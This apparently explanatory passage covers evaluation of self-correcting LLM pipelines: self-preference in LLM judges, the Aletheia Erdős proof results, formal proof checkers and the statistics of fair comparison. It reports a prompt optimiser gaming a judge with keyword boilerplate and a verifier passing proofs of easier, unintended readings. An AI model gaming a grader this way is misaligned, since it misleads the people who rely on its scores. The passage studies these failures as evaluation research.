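The models could improve their translations when the criticism was accurate. Xu and colleagues replaced the self-criticism with a tool that compared each translation with the reference and reported the location, type and severity of each error. This oracle check did not supply the correct wording. The score for GPT-4's translation of the mouse sentence rose from −11 to −1 in two revisions.

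### Do judges favour their own work?

A model that scores its own text higher than other models' text may be biased, or its text may be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested these explanations on questions with known answers and found that much of the preference shown by strong models was justified. Harmful bias was most persistent on questions that the judge had answered badly. This is a problem for a self-correcting pipeline, because the model has to recognise its own wrong answers.

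Some of that bias may also arise because a judge that can't solve a problem may pass a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on its own answers with its verdicts on another model's, and found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

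Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured false passes directly. They asked 12 models whether programs would pass particular tests, then looked only at tests the programs had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own programs 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Its verdicts were right 97% of the time overall, so it probably passed very few of the other models' failing programs, and dividing by such a small number makes the ratio large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly passed its own programs 1.8 times as often as those of unrelated models, and Qwen3 235B showed no clear preference.

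Some of this could be because a strong programmer's remaining errors tend to be subtle and harder to spot. But when programs were grouped by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On simple writing instructions, such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 models had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Pombal and colleagues also studied medical chat, where many criteria are subjective. GPT-5's scores favored its own responses by about four points out of 100 relative to other models' responses, while two Llama 4 models scored their own responses more harshly than others'. The reference scores came from a majority vote of five models, so the figures measure disagreement with other models and may not match doctors' judgments.

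In a different kind of test, Guey and Bougault (2026) found that models were not noticeably reluctant to fix concrete faults in drafts they had written. For *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, they offered models corrections that a program had already verified. Models that had written the draft earlier in the same conversation rejected 15.3% of the corrections, and other models seeing the draft for the first time rejected 20.4%. The study covered 85 drafts by four mid-tier models and can't rule out differences smaller than about 13 points.

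Information about authorship can also affect a judge's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models scored sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared list, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges were not told who had made the selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. A developer can avoid this effect by leaving authorship out of the judge's prompt.

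### A judge from another model family

Using a judge from a different company is a common precaution, and it removes some bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families judge pairs of answers. No model judged its own text, but each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a same-family judge than from the other judges. Same-family text was also about twice as predictable, word for word, to the judge. Adjusting for predictability reduced the effect by 61%, so familiarity may explain much of it.

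Models from different families can share a bias towards model-written text that is much larger than their preference for their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. All five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to the human ones, choosing them 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. Across products, films and research papers, models favoured their own text by only 1.9 points more than the other patterns predicted, which could be chance. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, but if newer models behave the same way, changing the judge's family would leave most of the shared bias in place.

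A reviewer from a second model family may be more useful for finding specific errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 did not review them significantly better than Claude did in a fresh session, but the two models found partly different errors. Together, one review from each model found 56.7% of the errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from mixing families.

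*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) also used the same planted errors to compare reviews in a new session with reviews in the original conversation. Claude scored 28.6% in a new session, better than the 21.7% it scored when it reviewed a second time in the original conversation. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were right. A single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the new session, but this result depends on Song's decision to exclude one run whose records could not be verified.

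In Pombal and colleagues' experiment on writing instructions, a majority vote of five models from different families was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it. None of these studies repeated the essay loop with both a judge from another family and human raters, so it is unclear how much such a judge would narrow the gap between model and human scores. A fresh session may be worth trying first, since Pan and colleagues' offline judge, the same model without the session history, scored much more like the human raters.

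### Rising scores in newer pipelines

Revisions by recent models still get higher scores from model judges, often with no scores from human readers for comparison. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise abstracts of machine-learning papers for ten rounds. Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared three versions of each of ten abstracts and scored each version from 1 to 5.

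| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| After one round | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| After ten rounds | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Gemini, the judge, chose the final version every time and gave it perfect scores on all three qualities. Most of the editing happened in the first few rounds, and with randomness turned off, the text stopped changing after 2.6 rounds on average. The abstracts may well have become clearer, but without human ratings the experiment can't distinguish better writing from writing that fits a preference GPT-5.5 and Gemini share.

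*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes how a program that automatically improved prompts came to exploit a judge. The judge gave higher scores to explanations containing certain keywords, so the program rewrote the prompt to make every explanation begin with a standard passage full of them. This raised the scores without adding any substance. The judge was also less reliable than it had first looked, matching human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software projects used to tune it but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

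A judge can rank outputs well and still give a misleading pass rate. *CogEvol* (2026) describes a system that generates educational web pages and scores them automatically. On 128 pages, the system's ranking agreed fairly well with human raters' (rank correlation about 0.75). But its average score was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human average was 0.25. The automatic scores could therefore help choose the better of two pages, but a pass mark of 0.5 would probably let through many pages that people scored much lower.

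When people rated successive edits, more editing did not always improve the ratings. *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most correct edits of three models but inserted so much text that the meaning drifted and users rated the results lower. GPT-4o made less accurate but more cautious edits, and its improvements held up better over repeated rounds. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) recommends revising an answer only when its estimated quality is too low for use. This would protect good drafts from needless changes, but it may also let weak drafts through if the estimate comes from an LLM judge.

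## Mathematical proofs: model verifiers, expert graders and proof checkers

A proof either establishes its theorem or doesn't, but very few people can check one at research level, so developers have good reason to let a model do it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a self-correcting pipeline called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. The pipeline's own verifier passed 212 solutions, but mathematicians found that only 13 of them correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

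### How Aletheia generates, verifies and revises

Aletheia works in ordinary mathematical English and has three parts, all built on Google's Gemini models. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier looks for flaws in it, and a Reviser edits it. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows three possible verdicts. If the Verifier finds the solution correct, the pipeline returns it. If the solution needs minor fixes, it goes to the Reviser and then back to the Verifier. If it has a critical flaw, the Generator starts again. The loop also ends if the pipeline reaches a preset limit, and the pipeline can report that it has failed.

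The developers describe the system in more detail in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). They found that separating a finished solution from the reasoning that produced it let a model recognise flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning can make a wrong conclusion look well supported. The second explanation fits the essay experiment, in which GPT-3.5 agreed much more with the human raters when it couldn't see the earlier rounds.

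### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, published the results at every stage.

| Stage | Number | Share of graded solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | |
| Solutions the Verifier passed | 212 | |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | |
| **Graded by mathematicians** | **200** | **100%** |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
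| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't intend | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The internal pass rate was 30%. Of the graded solutions that had passed, 31.5% were valid proofs and 6.5% were valid proofs that also answered the intended question. Counting all 12 ambiguous solutions as correct would raise the 6.5% to only about 12%.

The 13 successes don't give a success rate for proving open problems, because in five of them Aletheia found an already published solution, which is useful but isn't a proof by the model. No one graded the 488 problems for which the pipeline returned no approved solution, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

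The expert judgments are also somewhat noisy. Most of the initial graders were not specialists in the relevant field, and they may have discarded some correct solutions as they worked quickly to cut the list to 27 candidates for the specialists.

Feng and colleagues emphasised these figures on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that evidence for AI speeding up mathematics usually consists of successes and leaves out the time people spend checking wrong solutions.

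### Correct proofs of the wrong question

Most of the 50 misdirected solutions came from ambiguous terms. "Convolution", for example, has more than one standard meaning in number theory. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's database explains which conventions it uses, but the researchers had not given Aletheia that information. In other cases, the database or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy.

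The errors were systematic. When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, even when an expert would have seen that it was unintended. A Verifier that interprets the question the same way will approve the result, much as a program can pass tests that a model wrote from the same misreading of the task.

Selection by the Verifier makes this worse, because misreadings are likely to be much more common among passing solutions than across all 700 problems. Aletheia usually fails when it reads a hard problem correctly, which gives the Verifier a chance to reject the attempt, but if it misreads the problem as an easy one, it often produces a valid proof that the Verifier should pass.

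Problem 75 shows how hard such mistakes can be to find. It asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists, and Aletheia's proof that it does was correct and not trivial. Feng and colleagues learned that the listed question wasn't the intended one only after consulting outside experts. The database had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated his own problem. In a stronger version of the question, the missing condition was a limit on the size of the network.

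Aletheia also answered that stronger version, but its solution contained an invalid step. The mathematicians repaired it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms.

### Nine, five or four new solutions

Accounts of the study give different numbers of new solutions because the researchers kept finding that others had already solved some of the problems. Their count was once as high as nine. The January 2026 paper listed five: problems 652, 654, 935, 1040 and 1051. By March, Feng and colleagues had reclassified problem 935 as one that Aletheia had solved independently but someone else had solved earlier, which left four. The total of 13 correct answers didn't change.

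Of the four problems, Aletheia fully resolved 652 and 1051, but only one part each of 654 and 1040. Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. The researchers judged that none of the four would merit a research paper alone, although people later worked with Aletheia and another Gemini system to extend the solution to 1051 into a paper.

The researchers call their count an upper bound because earlier solutions may still turn up. Problem 397, for example, is nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, so they treat its solution as already known. Novelty doesn't affect the 31.5% or the 6.5%, because a proof can be correct without being new. But an evaluation meant to identify new mathematics needs novelty as a third measure, and checking the literature took the researchers longer than any other step.

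### Why false passes dominate on hard problems

A check's error rates alone don't determine how far to trust a pass. In the notation of the retry formula, where a is the share of solutions that are right and the check accepts right ones with probability s and wrong ones with probability f, the ratio of right to wrong among passing solutions is

right / wrong = [a / (1 − a)] × [s / f]

The first factor describes the problems, and the second describes the check. The base rate is the share of solutions that are correct before checking. The table shows the effect of the base rate for a check that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones.

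| Solutions right before checking | Right among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 16% |
| 0.5% | 4% |

If 2% of solutions are right, 1,000 problems yield 20 right solutions and 980 wrong ones. The check passes 18 of the right ones and 98 of the wrong ones, so 98 of the 116 solutions that pass are wrong, even though the check rejects 90% of wrong solutions.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often Aletheia's Verifier passed wrong solutions. Excluding 12 ambiguous cases, there were 688 problems, and the Verifier approved technically correct solutions to 63 of them and wrong solutions to 137. If it rejected no correct solutions, the other 625 problems were all failures, and 137 of them (22%) ended with a false pass. If it rejected as many correct solutions as it approved, the rate was 137 of 562, or 24%. The Verifier therefore probably stopped more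 than three-quarters of the failures, but most of the solutions it approved (137 of 200) were wrong. The false-pass rates are for the whole loop, in which a wrong solution had several chances to pass.

For 90% of the passing solutions to be technically correct, the pipeline could have returned only seven flawed solutions alongside the 63 correct ones, a false-pass rate of about 1%. If solutions also had to answer the intended question, it could have returned only one wrong solution alongside the 13 right ones, out of 675 problems, to reach the same 90%.

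The Verifier still reduced the number of solutions people had to read by 70%. If it rejected few correct ones, it also raised the share of correct solutions from about 9% to 31.5%. A filter like this is useful for deciding what an expert should read first, but a developer shouldn't present its output as solved problems.

### Aletheia on easier problems

The same design is far more reliable when the model can solve more of the problems. Feng and colleagues also tested Aletheia on 30 olympiad-style problems and on an internal set of exercises for doctoral students. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports two runs on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' current research whose solutions had not yet been published.

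| Problems | Answered | Right among answered |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style | 29 of 30 | 96% |
| Doctoral exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| FirstProof, run A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, run B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Erdős problems | 212 of 700 | 31.5%, or 6.5% as intended |

The 96% seems to be an average mark, since the overall score of 93% on 30 problems works out to 96% on 29. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the Erdős run used an older and substantially weaker Gemini model. Better models, a better loop and clearer questions probably each account for some of the difference.

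The headline result of six problems solved for FirstProof counts the better of the two answers to each problem. The researchers used their own expertise to choose which answer to count, so a user without access to an expert would have got four or five right answers and one or two wrong ones.

Three of the 12 answers failed expert review after passing an additional check. After Aletheia finished, Gemini reviewed its answers under a separate prompt to act as a strict journal referee. It discarded one answer to problem 3, so neither run has an answer to that problem. It called run A's answer to problem 7 fixable and revised it, but experts found a critical flaw in the revised answer, which made a claim that holds only under a finiteness condition the proof never established. It also approved an incomplete answer to problem 8 and an answer to problem 5 that used an outdated meaning of a technical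 term.

Five of seven experts accepted run B's answer to problem 8. The seven largely agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether a proof with some sketchy steps met the researchers' standard of "publishable after minor revisions".

### An olympiad pipeline that demands five passes

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a competition in which school students write full proofs. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a loop in which one model writes a solution, improves it and then checks it step by step. The checking prompt distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where a step may be true but needs more support. The model can review the faults found and delete any that were listed by mistake before it revises the proof.

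The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes five checks. If each check accepts 95% of correct proofs and 30% of incorrect ones, and the verdicts are independent, 77% of correct proofs pass all five, compared with only 0.2% of incorrect ones. Rejecting some correct proofs does limited harm, because the loop can revise them or start again.

As with other repeated checks, though, real verdicts are not independent. If the verifier never detects the error in one wrong proof out of 20, the false-pass rate stays at or above 5% however many times it checks. Huang and Yang say that their verifier rarely misses critical errors and that a few more runs usually catch the ones it misses, but they didn't measure either rate.

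The pipeline solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The paper gives this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose one for human grading. The three models scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. Huang and Yang published their proofs in full but report no outside grades for them, so this comparison depends partly on their own judgement.

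Another contest provides stronger evidence. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. Those scores would have ranked 3rd and 92nd among the 434 human contestants.

Checking may not explain all of the pipeline's improvement. Gemini could use at most 32,768 tokens (words or word fragments) of reasoning per call, and it nearly always reached that limit on its first attempt at an IMO problem. Asking it to improve its solution gave it up to 32,768 more, and Huang and Yang saw clear improvement at that stage, before the verifier was used. The pipeline did not solve the sixth IMO problem with any of the three models.

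### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof checkers such as Lean avoid the usual false passes because they confirm every step of a proof. In the ratio above, f is practically zero for the theorem as stated, so a low base rate no longer matters. Even if thousands of the pipeline's attempts fail, one that passes is still a proof.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. A verifier with Aletheia's false-pass rate of 22% would also have accepted about 15 false solutions.

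However, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Solvers to Research* that a pass shows only that a particular formal statement follows from the stated axioms and definitions. It doesn't show that the statement matches the original question or that the result is new. A translation can be provable and free of errors in Lean but still change the question's meaning. When Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver-medal level on the 2024 IMO problems, experts had translated the problems for them.

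In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop infinite values in finite time when an outside force acts on it. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Lean can't settle that dispute because it checks the proof only against the formal statement.

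But checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. Liu reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic who had worked with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean. No one could read all of it, but a person can read the statement and the definitions it uses.

The Erdős study suggests what can go wrong when no one has reviewed the statements. Of its 63 technically correct solutions, 50 (79%) answered a question that Erdős didn't intend. If someone had written the same readings in Lean, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of each one. The solutions were in English, so the 79% doesn't estimate how often formal statements are wrong, and it would be far too high for a benchmark whose statements experts have checked.

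A few faulty formal statements matter when the problems are very hard. If two of 68 statements were accidentally easy because of translation errors, a model that solved those two and two correctly translated ones would have four valid Lean proofs, but only two would answer the intended question. The low base rate has the same effect as before, but here the errors come from the translation.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, reports that reviewers caught such a case and rejected Vaught's conjecture, a question in logic about how many structures of a certain kind can satisfy a theory. The source's version of the conjecture said that this number is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis rules out any size in between, so the conjecture follows immediately if one assumes that hypothesis.

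The project used AI agents to write and review the Lean statements for its benchmark. In such a pipeline, a sound checker verifies the proof, but a language model checks whether the formal statement matches the original question, and it can pass statements that don't. Jiang and colleagues make a similar point about FormalAlign, a trained model that scores how well a formal statement matches its source. It may save reviewers time, but a high score doesn't establish that the two mean the same thing.

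Formal checking also isn't available everywhere. Feng and colleagues chose a verifier that works in English partly because only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so a model writing in Lean has far fewer known results to build on.

### How far model checkers have come

Language models have become much better at checking proofs since the Erdős run, but the results depend heavily on how developers use them. Liu describes OSVerify, in which one agent proposes errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. Three leading models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, found no error in a number theory paper over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, it also found mistakes that the company's internal model had overlooked. Liu helped develop OSVerify and chose the cases, so these results don't give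 an error rate. But they show that many rounds of ordinary review can miss the same error every time, which is the weakness of a five-pass rule.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured progress more systematically in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using economics papers that estimate the effects of public policies. Their CRED benchmark classifies the kinds of error such papers can contain and measures a model's recall, the share of known errors it finds.

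| Date | Best recall |
|---|---|
| About 18 months before the study | About 30% |
| February 2026 | About 83% (one error in six missed) |
| July 2026 | 99% (Codex 5.6 Sol) |

Checking also became much cheaper. The lowest price of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% recall applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper contains more than one. In a revision loop, the model may therefore fix one error and pass a paper that still contains another.

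Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. A checker that listed dozens of possible errors in every paper could have very high recall and still not help readers decide which papers to trust. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, does account for them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott assessed precision separately, with an expert judging the reports, but they used Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. The precision result can't be paired with the 99% because the two figures describe different models.

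If a verifier had missed only 1% of the flawed proofs in the Erdős study, it would have passed about six of them instead of 137, and about 91% of its passes would have been technically correct. CRED can't show that this level of recall would carry over from economics papers to research proofs. Such a verifier wouldn't have removed the 50 solutions that answered the wrong question, because their proofs were valid.

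Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the models' confidence scores were still too unreliable for deciding which papers could go without human review, so a developer could not use them to send only the doubtful cases to a person.

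## How to design an evaluation that reports both measures

The running example in this section is an invented pipeline that answers questions about company contracts, such as how long a notice period is. A language model writes an answer and an LLM judge checks it. If the judge rejects the answer, the model revises it once and the judge checks it again. The test set has 500 questions, each about a different contract.

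### The external measure

The developer should decide how to score answers before running anything. Here, lawyers could write a reference answer to each question.

Unlike the score for DSPy's quizzes, the score should not include anything the check tests. For example, if the judge rejects answers without a citation, the developer should report citations separately.

The pipeline must also have no access to the reference answers, including through its prompts or stopping rule. The final test needs questions the developer did not use to improve the prompts. In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) took a similar precaution when a model revised its ratings of reasoning steps. They kept the revised ratings only if, on a fresh expert-labelled batch, the overall share of steps rated sound came closer to the experts' share.

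Every version of the pipeline needs the same scorer. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared a proof-checking pipeline with majority voting, but a model graded the pipeline's free-form answers, while software counted option letters for majority voting. Part of any difference between the two methods could therefore come from the scoring.

### What to log

For every question and round, the log should contain the full answer, the check's result, the number of tokens used and any failed calls. A script then records whether each answer was right, including answers that the pipeline later replaced, because the correction and corruption rates depend on the answers both before and after revision.

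*VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) freezes the log of verdicts before adding the correct answers, so scoring can't influence a verdict. It also records timeouts and unreadable verdicts as failures and counts their cost.

Evaluators can use the log to detect a retry loop that never runs. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) tested Reflexion, which retries when the model judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model judged its answer right on every question, so the internal pass rate was 100% and Reflexion never retried, but no error message appeared.

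*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) explains that recording only "right" or "wrong" loses information needed later. For example, if two of five answers to a question are right, a majority vote returns the wrong answer when the other three are identical, but the right answer is the most common when those three all differ.

### Comparison arms

The full pipeline gets 320 of the 500 questions right. To find out why, the developer needs to run simpler versions of the pipeline, called arms, on the same questions.

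| Arm | What it isolates | Right, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | The starting accuracy | 300 |
| Check without revision: return only answers that pass | How well the check separates right from wrong | 190, with 250 returned |
| Revision without check: revise every answer | What revision does when nothing protects right answers | 294 |
| Random verdict: revise the same number of answers, chosen at random | Whether the check chooses the right answers to revise | 297 |
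| Oracle check: revise only wrong answers | The gain with perfect error detection | 360 |
| Majority vote with the same number of calls | Whether the loop beats simple repetition | 326 |

The pipeline and the random-verdict arm both revise 250 answers, so the 23-question difference between them comes from which answers the check selects for revision. The oracle result shows that a better check could add up to 40 more correct answers without any improvement in the model's revisions.

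If the revision prompt doesn't depend on the judge's verdict, the developer can revise every answer once and calculate the random-verdict and oracle results from the log. If the prompt includes the judge's criticism, the developer has to run those two conditions separately, because the criticism can change the revision.

To measure the benefit of feedback, an evaluation needs to compare it with retries that omit it. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave small coding models up to eight retries on 378 short Python tasks. The smallest model solved 56.6% with one program and 68.8% when it retried with the test output. This 12.2-point gain can't be attributed to the test output, because the model also reached 68.8% when told only that its program was wrong, and 74.9% when it started again from the original prompt. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored between 80.2%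 and 82.8% with all the retry methods.

The models often returned nearly the same code when the retry prompt included their failed programs. The tests that triggered retries were also used for scoring, so every arm had an oracle check. The experiment therefore compares the information given in retry prompts, and can't measure how well a deployable check would work.

Another way to test feedback is to replace each error message with one from a different problem. The developer should confirm that the two messages differ. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), the replacement was identical to the original for 37 of 137 problems.

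### Matching the cost

The invented pipeline makes 500 calls to answer, 500 to check, 250 to revise and 250 to check again. That is an average of three calls per question, so the fair comparison is a vote among three independent answers.

Calls can differ greatly in length, so the comparison can change depending on whether usage is counted in calls, output tokens or all tokens. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, the pipeline used as many output tokens as about eight ordinary answers. With input tokens included, it used as many tokens as 19 ordinary answers.

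Mirzaei's method can match any token budget with little compute. It collects 16 independent answers per question, repeatedly draws smaller groups from them, and records each group's majority answer and token count. This gives a curve of accuracy against tokens used, from which the developer can read the accuracy at the pipeline's own token count.

In Mirzaei's experiment on mathematics problems, none of the more elaborate methods reliably beat voting with the same amount of compute. Methods in which the model inspected its own work scored below voting in all 18 comparisons. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

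Programs and essays seldom match exactly, so there may be no majority answer to return. For these outputs, the developer can use the same budget for fresh attempts and return the first one that passes the check.

### Accuracy, coverage and withheld answers

Coverage is the share of all questions for which the pipeline returns an answer. Accuracy among returned answers can rise simply because coverage falls. In the example, the judge accepts 190 right and 60 wrong first answers. After revision, it accepts 300 right and 145 wrong answers and still rejects 55.

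| Policy | Coverage | Right among returned | Right among all 500 | Wrong answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return every first answer | 100% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 200 |
| Return first answers that pass | 50% | 76.0% | 38.0% | 60 |
| Revise, then return everything | 100% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 180 |
| Revise, then return answers that pass | 89% | 67.4% | 60.0% | 145 |

The second policy has the highest accuracy among returned answers but answers only 38% of the questions correctly. The last policy gives users no more correct answers than the original model did, but 55 fewer wrong ones.

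If a pipeline halts with an error after its last retry, the developer can accidentally create the same effect by leaving the halted questions out of the average. In the example, this would raise reported accuracy from 64.0% to 67.4%.

Withholding answers may still be the right choice. Compared with returning everything, the last policy withholds 20 right answers and 35 wrong ones. Withholding them is better if a wrong answer does more than 20/35, or 57%, as much harm as a right answer does good. Readers can judge this only if the report gives both accuracy figures and the coverage.

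Coverage, the share of items for which a result is accepted, also matters when checks are repeated. Hu and colleagues simulated a check whose verdict was wrong 35% of the time and accepted a result only when at least four of five verdicts agreed. Accepted results were right 89.5% of the time, but only 49.2% of items had one, so the rule gave a correct result for about 44% of all items.

### Is the gain more than chance?

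A gain of 1.4 points on 500 questions, like the one in DSPy's multi-hop pipeline, is seven net corrections. How convincing that is depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. McNemar's test uses only those answers. If revision had no effect on average, each change would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. With F answers fixed and B broken, the test statistic is

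z = (F − B) / √(F + B)

A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. All three rows below have seven net corrections.

| Fixed | Broken | z | Exact p | Mid-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 20 | 1.02 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.94 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.33 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if fixes and breaks were equally likely. For the second row, 378 of the 8,192 possible sequences of thirteen coin tosses contain three heads or fewer. Doubling that share to cover both directions gives the exact p of 0.09. The third row comes from a worked example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), where the test set had only 20 items.

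Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against the exact test because it is too cautious. Its calculated false-positive rate averaged 2.0% across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs, well below the intended 5%. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed count from the exact two-sided p-value, and its false-positive rate never exceeded 5%.

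The invented pipeline fixed 42 answers and broke 22, so z is 20/√64, or 2.5. A confidence interval is more useful than the p-value alone because it shows how large the gain might be. The standard error of the gain is √((d − g²) / N), where N is the number of questions, g is the gain and d is the share of questions whose correctness changed. Here it is 1.6 points, so the 95% interval around the 4.0-point gain is 0.9 to 7.1 points.

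With several arms, some comparisons will look significant by chance. The developer should choose the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing. In Mirzaei's study, ten of 36 comparisons showed a method reliably below voting, but only two of those results remained significant after a correction for all 36.

### How many questions to use

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of questions needed:

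N = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of g at the 5% level. An answer that changes from one wrong answer to another doesn't count towards d.

| Share changing between right and wrong | Questions needed to detect a 2-point gain | Smallest gain detectable with 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 503 | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 974 | 2.8 points |
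| 10% | 1,955 | 3.9 points |
| 20% | 3,917 | 5.6 points |

The first row has the same share of changes as 10 fixes and 3 breaks in 500 questions. With 27 fixes and 20 breaks in 500, the share is 9.4%, and the developer would need about 3,760 questions to reliably detect a gain of 1.4 points.

General-purpose calculators can give misleading sample sizes. In Kotawala's comparison of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the correct sample size was 1,028. Three common formulas and tools gave 515 after a natural but mistaken adjustment for both models answering the same questions.

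The developer seldom knows d but can estimate it from a pilot. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (Schepers, Brannath and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for clinical trials that applies directly here. A script counts how many outcomes changed without revealing how many were improvements, and the researchers use that count to set the final sample size. Because they don't see the direction of the changes, they can keep the pilot data without raising the false-positive rate.

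A nonsignificant result does not show that revision has no effect. To show that accuracy changed by less than two percentage points either way, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within that range. If 10% of answers change and the true gain is zero, an 80% chance of showing this requires about 2,140 questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that yields 1,546, but that sample size gives only about a 60% chance, because the interval can extend past either end of the range.

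### When a judge supplies the external measure

If lawyers can't score every answer, the developer may use a second LLM judge that plays no part in the loop. Its errors bias the result, but the developer can correct for them. The Rogan–Gladen correction comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, a share s of right ones and a share f of wrong ones, then

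true accuracy = (p − f) / (s − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. On average, this judge would accept 66.0% of the contract pipeline's first answers and 68.4% of its final ones, a raw gain of 2.4 points. Correcting for the judge's errors gives an accuracy of 60.0% for the first answers and (0.684 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 64.0%, for the final ones, which recovers the true gain of 4 points.

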